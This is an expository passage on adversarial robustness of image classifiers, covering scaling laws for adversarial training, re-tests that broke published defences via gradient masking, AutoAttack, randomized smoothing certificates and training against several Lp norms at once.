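Most of the improvement since 2017 has come from more data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers now add artificial ones from image generators. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. They reached 73.71%, about three points above the previous best method. A network they trained on generated images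 alone scored 71.7%. They used nearly the same inner-loop attack as Mądry and colleagues, PGD with steps of 2/255, but took ten steps instead of seven.

To find out how far this could go, they trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but $E$ does not. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula showed that earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder did about one point better with the same computing budget.

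The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The best model of 2024 used somewhat more than $10^{21}$. This is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and it assumes the training methods and network designs of 2024. A better algorithm could considerably change the computation required.

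Because the predicted ceiling was below 100%, three members of the research team tested whether people would do any better. They tried to classify the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the 73.71% model. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. This estimate is rough because the three people knew the purpose of the study, and because the attack targeted the network; changes designed to fool people might have fooled them more often. But the same three people scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack, and not just the poor quality of such tiny pictures, caused some of their errors.

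Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer showed a recognisable example of their original class. In some, the object had become unclear. In about two-fifths, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the object now looked like something else. So for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the usual assumption that a small change preserves the correct label fails at 8/255. A model that classified these images by what they now show would be marked wrong. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, but the gap remains about 17 points.

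## Image defences that failed against attacks designed for them

PGD training was one of many defences that researchers proposed for image classifiers in the late 2010s, and most of the others failed against later attacks. Their inventors had usually foreseen the right kind of change, small alterations to the pixels within an Lp limit, but underestimated how well an attacker could search among those alterations. In 2018 and again in 2020, researchers designed a separate attack for each of a batch of recently published defences. Under these attacks, most of the defences' accuracies fell far below the published figures, many of them to zero.

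### The 2018 re-test

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The papers presenting these defences all claimed robustness against white-box attackers. The study left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs and one that considered only black-box attackers. Each attack stayed within the threat model that the defence's inventors had chosen, so a successful attack meant that the published robustness figure was wrong.

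"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The two defences that held were both forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of masking. One form, shattered gradients, occurs when a defence contains a step whose gradient is wrong or does not exist. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero.

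Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time they run, which makes the gradients random (the paper's term is "stochastic"). One of the nine does this by resizing each image by a random amount and padding it with a random border. A gradient computed for one size and border may point the wrong way for the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long computation before classifying the image. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to rebuild the picture, pixel by pixel, as a more typical one. The gradient of a long computation is a product with one factor for each step, so it can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. With 100 steps, the product is about $10^{-30}$ if each factor is 0.5 and about $4\times10^{17}$ if each is 1.5.

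### A defence that rounds pixel values

A masked gradient can make a useless defence look perfect, as a small example shows. The linear classifier from the first worked example multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the sum is above zero. Suppose a defender first rounds every pixel to the nearest of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, or 0.031, far less than the 0.2 between rounded values, so most pixels will round to the same value as before and the defence seems sensible.

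The rounded value changes only at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Everywhere else it is constant, so its gradient is zero. PGD changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixels stay the same. The classifier would therefore be exactly as accurate in a test with PGD as it is without an attack.

But a pixel just below a threshold jumps by a full 0.2 when the attacker pushes it across. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share of $5\times 8/255$, or 15.7%, lie close enough to a threshold on the side that the attacker needs. That is about 482 pixels, and together they shift the score by

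$$482\times 0.2\times 0.01\approx 0.96.$$

This shift is the same as without rounding. A cat picture that scores 0.5 after rounding still falls to −0.46. Rounding stops most pixels from contributing to the attack, but makes each remaining pixel contribute about six times as much.

*MoCo-EA* (2026) deliberately uses this same rounding step to disable gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 images. In that setting, an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate changes and depends less on the gradient, did much better than the usual attacks.

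### The two standard repairs

The first repair replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation, but only while computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the image forwards through the whole defence, including the rounding, to get the classifier's actual output. In the backward pass, the attacker treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged, which is nearly true. In the example, the gradient for each pixel is then its weight. The first step of the attack moves every pixel the full 8/255 in the right direction, and the label changes.

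In a neural network, the substitute gradient is only approximate, so the attack takes more steps. The attack also works much better when the attacker keeps the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

Rounding was one of five image transformations in a defence for ImageNet photographs. The strongest of the five kept more than 60% accuracy in its inventors' tests but fell to 0% in the re-test. For thermometer encoding, the attackers replaced the jump from zero to one with a gradual slope, and accuracy fell from a published 50% to 0%. For PixelDefend, they ignored the rebuilding step on the backward pass, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

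The second repair deals with randomness by averaging over it, a technique known as Expectation over Transformation. If $t$ is a random transformation and $f$ the classifier, the attacker follows

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At every step, the attack draws $n$ random transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves in the average direction, so the resulting change to the image works for most draws instead of one. The inventors of random resizing had called an attack over many of its random choices "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The averaged attack reduced it to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times they tested it. Another defence switches off neurons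 at random, and ten draws per step were enough to defeat it.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues avoided the defence's long computation by searching over the generator's inputs, and found adversarial digits that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these digits unchanged, but the real version finds the closest digit only approximately, and its small errors made the attack fail. A second attack, using the smooth substitution, fooled the classifier on 45% of the digits.

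### Why PGD training survived

Under the new attacks, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, in line with their published result. Their method changes only the network's weights, so an attacker can differentiate the trained network like any other. Training against a single gradient step can still teach a network to mask its gradient, as happened with FGSM. Masking seems much harder against a search that starts from a different random point each time and takes many steps.

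Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking, and Mądry and colleagues had tested for all of them. An evaluation is suspect if

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack
- an attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none
- a larger limit does not help the attacker.

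Thermometer encoding's original paper already showed the second symptom, in that an attack that should have been weaker did more damage. With adversarial training, the encoded network was 80% accurate under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% accurate under examples copied from another network. The re-test reduced accuracy to 30%, considerably below that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which did not use the encoding. The attack used in training could not find worst-case inputs, so the network learned to resist only weaker ones. A defence that blocks the attack used in training can therefore make the network less robust.

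The other defence that held up, cascade adversarial training, did so because its inventors had made only modest claims. They had tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training at the same limit.

### The 2020 re-test

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the defences had improved along with the tests. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each defence had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if the researchers expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they selected,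 and all thirteen fell short of their published results.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of seven of these defences on CIFAR-10. The L∞ limit was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | How it works | Inventors' attacks | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | sets all but the most active neurons in each layer to zero | 50.0 | 0.16 |
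| Error-correcting codes | combines networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | averages networks trained to differ in their wrong guesses | 48.4 | 0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | trains each class towards a fixed target point | 24 | under 0.5 |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with random other images | 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | deletes random pixels and reconstructs them | 50 | 32 |
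| Asymmetrical adversarial training | trains one robust detector for each class | 55 | 37 |

Existing methods were enough to break ensemble diversity. The original evaluation had run PGD for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. They then used a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already gets wrong and moves back towards the original. After a few repetitions, this attack had succeeded on every image.

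The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. Tiny changes to the image switch different neurons on and off, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any point is valid only very close to that point. The attackers averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image and recovered the general slope of the loss. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence to adversarial training had destroyed the robustness that the training provides on its own.

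Some defences try to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The 2019 paper "The Odds are Odd" proposed flagging images whose class scores change unusually when noise is added, and reported catching 71.4% of attacks. PGD attacks are easy to detect this way because they push the network into abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught only 17% of these attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, though it still flagged some clean images.

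Tramèr and colleagues defeated the thirteen defences using only known techniques, and the researchers who proposed twelve of them confirmed the results. Most of the original evaluations had failed because the attack had too few steps or maximised a quantity that could rise without fooling the classifier.

The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of all defences would fail. Some of the ideas helped a little. The network inside ME-Net, trained on reconstructed images without adversarial examples, kept about 10% accuracy when attacked on its own, where an ordinary network would be close to zero. But adversarial training alone would have done better than the full defence. Mixup inference added about one percentage point to the 42.5% accuracy of the network it was meant to protect.

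Tramèr and colleagues warn against turning their attacks into a checklist, because a defence can be built to stop any fixed attack without being robust, as rounding stops PGD. The warning also applies outside image classification. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested defences for language models with attacks designed for them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same mistake in research on attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. New defences there change the gradients that the attacks depend on, but their inventors still test them with fixed attacks.

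### AutoAttack

Designing an attack by hand takes expertise, and few reviewers have time to do it for every new paper. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that anyone can run without adjusting any settings. It addresses two weaknesses of PGD.

One weakness of the standard PGD attack is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD instead starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation limit. At set points, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

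The other weakness is the usual loss, called cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Suppose that a network gives three classes the scores 10, 4 and 2, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.997, and the gradient is in proportion to the remaining 0.003. If the network multiplied all its scores by 100, it would make exactly the same decisions, but the remainder would be so small that the computer would round it to zero. PGD would then have nothing to follow. Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio,

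$$\frac{\text{highest score of a wrong class}-\text{score of the correct class}}{\text{highest score}-\text{third-highest score}}.$$

In the example it is $(4-10)/(10-2)=-0.75$, with or without the factor of 100. It is positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD twice, once with the usual loss and once with the new one. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a black-box method that searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because a network can withstand one attack and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0.00% with the new one.

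Croce and Hein tested 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The figure for Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several defences whose inventors had claimed to beat it turned out to be much less robust. All the most robust defences were variations on adversarial training.

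Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should pass, and *RobustBench* adopted it in that role. A fixed test cannot replace attacks designed for a particular defence, however. K-winners-take-all networks kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to detectors. But it was the stronger attack on ME-Net with adversarial training, leaving 26.3% accuracy compared with 32% for the attack designed by hand, so people who design attacks can miss weaknesses too.

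### Proving that no attack exists

The alternative to testing is to prove, for a given image, that no change within a stated radius alters the label. Such a proof is called a certificate. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$, so attacks invented later cannot reduce it.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to obtain certificates. One is formal verification, which expresses the network and the limit on changes to the image as a system of constraints for a solver. Finding an exact answer is NP-complete for common networks, so with every known method the computing time can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Faster verifiers solve a simplified problem and sometimes fail to certify a safe image.

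A second approach builds networks whose scores provably cannot change faster than a known rate, the Lipschitz constant $L$. If the highest score exceeds the next by a margin $m$, no change to the input with an L2 length up to $m/(L\sqrt2)$ can alter the label. With $L=1$ and a margin of 1.5, that radius is 1.06, and computing it takes a single run of the network. The bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' constants, so 50 layers that could each double a change give a bound of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, and a radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore constrain every layer to a constant of 1, which makes the network harder to train.

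The third approach, randomized smoothing, can turn any classifier into a certified one. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee that the method provides. It works as follows:

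1. Train an ordinary classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value.
2. To classify a new image, make many copies with fresh noise and have the classifier label each one.
3. Return the most common label. This vote is the smoothed classifier.
4. For a certificate, label a much larger number of copies, and calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of the winning label and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of any other.
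5. Convert the two probabilities into a radius.

The formula for the last step is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 0.99 it gives 2.326, and for 0.01 it gives −2.326. With noise of 0.5 and these two probabilities,

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.326+2.326)\approx 1.16.$$

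No attack can alter the smoothed classifier's label with a change whose L2 length is below 1.16. A change of length 1 can turn one pixel value from black to white, or alter a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. The classifier labels 99% of the cloud "cat" and 1% "dog". An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, all of the "dog" region lies in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary 2.326 standard deviations from the cloud's original centre. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a change of length 1 moves the cloud by two standard deviations. The boundary is then 0.326 standard deviations from the centre, and "cat" still wins about 63% of the vote. A change of length 1.16 moves the centre to the boundary, and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement is worse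 for the defender and that nobody could certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The vote is an estimate, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 100,000 to estimate its probability, and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only 0.99993, which caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which cannot produce a wrong label but can often make the classifier abstain.

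### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

On ImageNet in 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Adding more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy fell from 67% for the model used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card, while predicting its label from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

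Later versions of smoothing first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and then apply a strong ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on this and chooses a noise level for each image, which eases the trade-off between accuracy at small radii and accuracy at large ones. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that diffusion-based methods still had the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet among the methods it compared, but took 9 to 12 times as long as its own method.

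Progress at larger radii has been modest. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, higher than all the methods it was compared with. The 2019 results were 37% at a smaller radius and 19% at a larger one.

Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant now scale to ImageNet as well. Earlier ones mostly had no more than 32 million weights, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with one to two billion weights. Their main layers were kept orthogonal, so they could rotate or reflect their input but never stretch it. These networks improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones of this kind, and accuracy kept rising with size. Their certificates are certain and need no sampling, unlike those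 from smoothing.

### Where the proof stops

These ImageNet results all use the L2 norm, whereas most work on adversarial training uses L∞. An L2 certificate implies an L∞ certificate with a radius smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because changing each of $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ produces a change of L2 length $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The L2 radius of 1.16 covers an L∞ change of about 5.4/255 for a 32 by 32 colour image, but less than 0.8/255 for a 224 by 224 one.

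To certify the usual 8/255 at that larger size, smoothing would need an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the radius is at most $3.8\sigma$, so the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white and would leave nothing of the picture.

Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise that certifies an L∞ radius $\epsilon$ for every possible classifier must have variance at least proportional to $d\epsilon^2$ in nearly all pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concludes that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as images grow.

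These results concern smoothing. Other methods can certify robustness to L∞ changes, but so far only on a small scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) still used a seven-layer network, with changes limited to 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks that lead *RobustBench* are far larger, but their 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 has not been proved. A defender who wants L∞ robustness on realistic images must therefore still rely on adversarial training and on the quality of the attacks used to test it.

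A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for every nearby image.

The proof gives no protection outside the certified radius, and changes that people would hardly notice can lie far outside it. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 1% of the full range is a change of length 3.9, larger than any radius in the 2019 results. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but are still hard to see. It continues until the model gives the wrong label and produces a certificate for it. The certificate is valid, since images close to the altered one do get the same label, but a user who sees only the altered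 image and its certificate can't tell that the label is wrong.

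## Training against several known kinds of change at once

PGD training makes an image classifier more robust to changes within the norm its developers chose, usually L∞, but helps much less against other changes. Developers who also know about L1 and L2 attacks could add those to the training. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). When the attacker could choose among the attacks, their networks were more robust than any network trained on a single attack. Against each individual attack, however, they did worse than the network trained only on that attack. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for one artificial task, no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks.

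### Why one norm does not cover another

The usual limits on changes to a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, are 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, over three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 uses the whole L2 limit and is about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Under the L1 limit, an attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1. The table gives the largest size, in each norm, that a change within each limit can have.

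| Limit on the change | Largest L∞ size | Largest L2 size | Largest L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in L∞ | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| 0.5 in L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| 12 in L1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Whichever limit the attacker respects, some of the allowed changes exceed the other two.

Classifiers differ in which of these changes they can withstand. For the linear classifier from the earlier examples, whose weights are 0.01 or −0.01, an L∞ attack shifts the score by 0.96, but an L1 attack shifts it by only $12\times0.01=0.12$, too little to relabel a cat picture with a score of 0.5. A second classifier gives 100 of the values weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and ignores the rest. The L∞ attack shifts its score by about 0.16, but the L1 attack can shift it by $12\times0.05=0.6$, enough to relabel a picture with a score of 0.5. Spreading the weight over many values protects against L1 attacks but exposes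 the classifier to L∞ attacks, and concentrating it does the opposite.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found a similar imbalance in the PGD-trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues. The network kept 88% accuracy at the L∞ limit of 0.3 used in its training, but only 35% at an L2 limit of 1.5. When the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount, its accuracy fell to 0%, while an ordinary network's fell to 19%. For half of the digits, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool the PGD-trained network, compared with nine for the ordinary one. L∞ training had therefore made the network easier to fool by changing a few pixels a lot, probably because its thresholds respond strongly to any dark pixel raised above 0.3.

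Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh thought that description somewhat unfair, since the network did what its developers had trained it to do. Schott and colleagues built an alternative that learned what each digit typically looks like and chose the digit that best explained the image. One version kept 80% accuracy under L2 attacks and 8% under L∞ attacks, and another kept 39% under L2 and 77% under L∞, so neither resisted both.

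The same pattern appears with photographs. *Auto-ART* reports that ten models from the *RobustBench* leaderboard were on average 23.5 points less accurate under the worst of several norms than under L∞ alone, and that the L∞-trained models were weakest against L1 attacks.

### Two rules for combining attacks

For every training image, Tramèr and Boneh run a separate attack for each kind of change. If attack $k$ finds the change $\delta_k$, the training program can then lower one of two quantities:

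$$\text{worst attack: }\max_k L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y),\qquad \text{average: }\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y).$$

Suppose the L∞, L2 and L1 versions of an image have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. Under the worst-attack rule, the program trains only on the L1 version, while under the average rule it trains on all three, with an average loss of 0.9. The worst-attack rule suits defense against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each image. Both rules require running every attack at each training step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

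A model trained against several attacks can be scored by its average accuracy or its union accuracy. Average accuracy is the mean of its accuracies under the separate attacks. Union accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack, and it matters more for security. A model that is 70% accurate under each of two attacks has an average accuracy of 70%, but its union accuracy can be anywhere from 40%, if the attacks fool it on entirely different images, to 70%, if they fool it on the same ones.

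Training also requires a fast attack for each norm, but the standard L1 attack was slow. The steepest L1 step changes only the input value with the largest gradient, so PGD needs many steps. Tramèr and Boneh made L1 training practical by changing a group of values with large gradients at each step.

### Results on digits and photographs

For the digits, the limits were 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Tramèr and Boneh used only L∞ and L1 attacks, with smaller limits than usual of 4/255 and about 7.8. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 test images.

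| Training attacks | Digits: L∞ | L1 | L2 | all three | Photographs: L∞ | L1 | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| L2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 | – | – | – |
| All, average rule | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| All, worst-attack rule | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

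If the attacks did not conflict, one network could match every specialist, and its union accuracy could be as high as the lowest specialist score, which is 71.8% for digits and 66.2% for photographs. Training with the worst-attack rule fell short of these figures by 19.4 points on digits and 5.1 on photographs.

Some of the shortfall on digits came from weak attacks in training. The network trained with the worst-attack rule kept 75.7% accuracy under L2 attacks that follow the gradient, but 59.7% under an attack that uses only the network's decisions. The network had learned thresholds that masked its gradients, so the attacks used in training never found the most damaging L2 and L1 changes. The digit results therefore cannot establish how much of the shortfall comes from a real conflict between norms.

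The networks trained on photographs showed no such masking. They reached 100% accuracy against both attacks on the training images, and the shortfall appeared on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not find features that resist both attacks. The two attacks mostly succeeded on the same images, since the union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under both attacks) was 61.1%, close to the average accuracy of 64.1%.

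### A task with an unavoidable conflict

The theorem uses the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. In the earlier example, one strong feature, always 1 or −1, equals the label in 95% of cases. The 10,000 weak features each have a mean only 0.03 from zero, but their average predicts the label very reliably.

An L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can shift every weak feature enough to look like the other class, but can hardly move the strong one. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2, and that sum is typically 300 away from zero. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that averages the weak features.

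Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier does better by using both the strong feature and the weak features. If the L∞ attacker rewrites the weak features of an input of class +1, the strong feature suggests +1 and the weak features suggest −1. If the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input of class −1, the result is the same combination with exactly the same probabilities. The correct answers differ, so any answer that is right for one of these inputs is wrong for the other.

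To turn this into a bound, let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature comes from class +1 and the weak ones from class −1. Let $b$ be the probability that it answers +1 for the reverse combination. Since the two classes are equally common, its accuracies under these attacks are

$$A_\infty=\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12(1+b-a),$$

and they always add up to 1. Stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower them. So the average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%, and so is the union accuracy. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 does just as well. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

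The conflict depends on the limits as well as the data. If the L1 limit were below 1, the attacker could not change the strong feature's sign, and a classifier using that feature alone would be 95% accurate under both attacks. The theorem does not show whether the usual limits are large enough to cause such a conflict in photographs. The CIFAR-10 results rule out a total conflict at the limits tested, because 61.1% union accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

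Tramèr and Boneh warn that data this simple does not necessarily show what is inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial patterns in photographs that behave somewhat like the features in the task. *TaFD* (2026) offers a related explanation that does not depend on this particular distribution. If training makes a network ignore the directions that one attack uses, the network's output must change faster along other directions to keep the classes equally far apart, and a different attack can exploit that. This analysis treats the network as linear near each image, so it explains why a conflict is likely but does not prove that one must occur.

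### Searching all the norms together

The worst-attack rule runs each search separately and compares only the end points. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate searches with a single one that can switch norms along the way. At every step, their method, multi steepest descent, does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
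2. It tries an L∞ step, which moves every value by the same amount, an L2 step, which moves values in proportion to the gradient, and an L1 step, which moves only a few values.
3. It pulls each result back within the limit for its own norm.
4. It keeps the result with the highest loss.

On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, this training reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the average rule and 34.9% for the worst-attack rule. On digits, it reached 58.4%, compared with 34.9% for the average rule and 42.1% for the worst-attack rule. The two older rules ranked in opposite order on the two data sets, and their results depended heavily on training settings. Only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried on digits brought the worst-attack rule above 40%.

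A later comparison on CIFAR-10, with the same network design and almost the same limits, did not reproduce the advantage on photographs. The worst-attack rule reached 44.0% and multi steepest descent 43.9%. Multi steepest descent still takes less computation, since it needs only one gradient per step for all three norms, but its earlier 12-point lead over the worst-attack rule was probably due to the settings.

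### Training on L1 and L∞ only

That comparison comes from Croce and Hein (2021), *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. They argued that training doesn't have to include every norm on the list, because L2 attacks can be left out.

A model can resist every change within the L∞ and L1 limits and still have no guarantee against many changes within the L2 limit. An attacker can exceed the L∞ limit by changing one value by slightly more than 8/255, and exceed the L1 limit by spreading a total change of slightly more than 12 over all the others. The combined change has an L2 length of only about 0.22, well within the L2 limit of 0.5.

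For a linear classifier, however, it does. If the weights are $w$, the largest shifts in the score that the L∞, L1 and L2 attackers can cause are

$$\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1,\qquad \epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty,\qquad \epsilon_2\|w\|_2.$$

For any weights, $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$. So if the L∞ and L1 shifts are both too small to change the label, the L2 shift is too small as well, provided that

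$$\epsilon_2\le\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}=\sqrt{12\times\tfrac{8}{255}}\approx 0.61.$$

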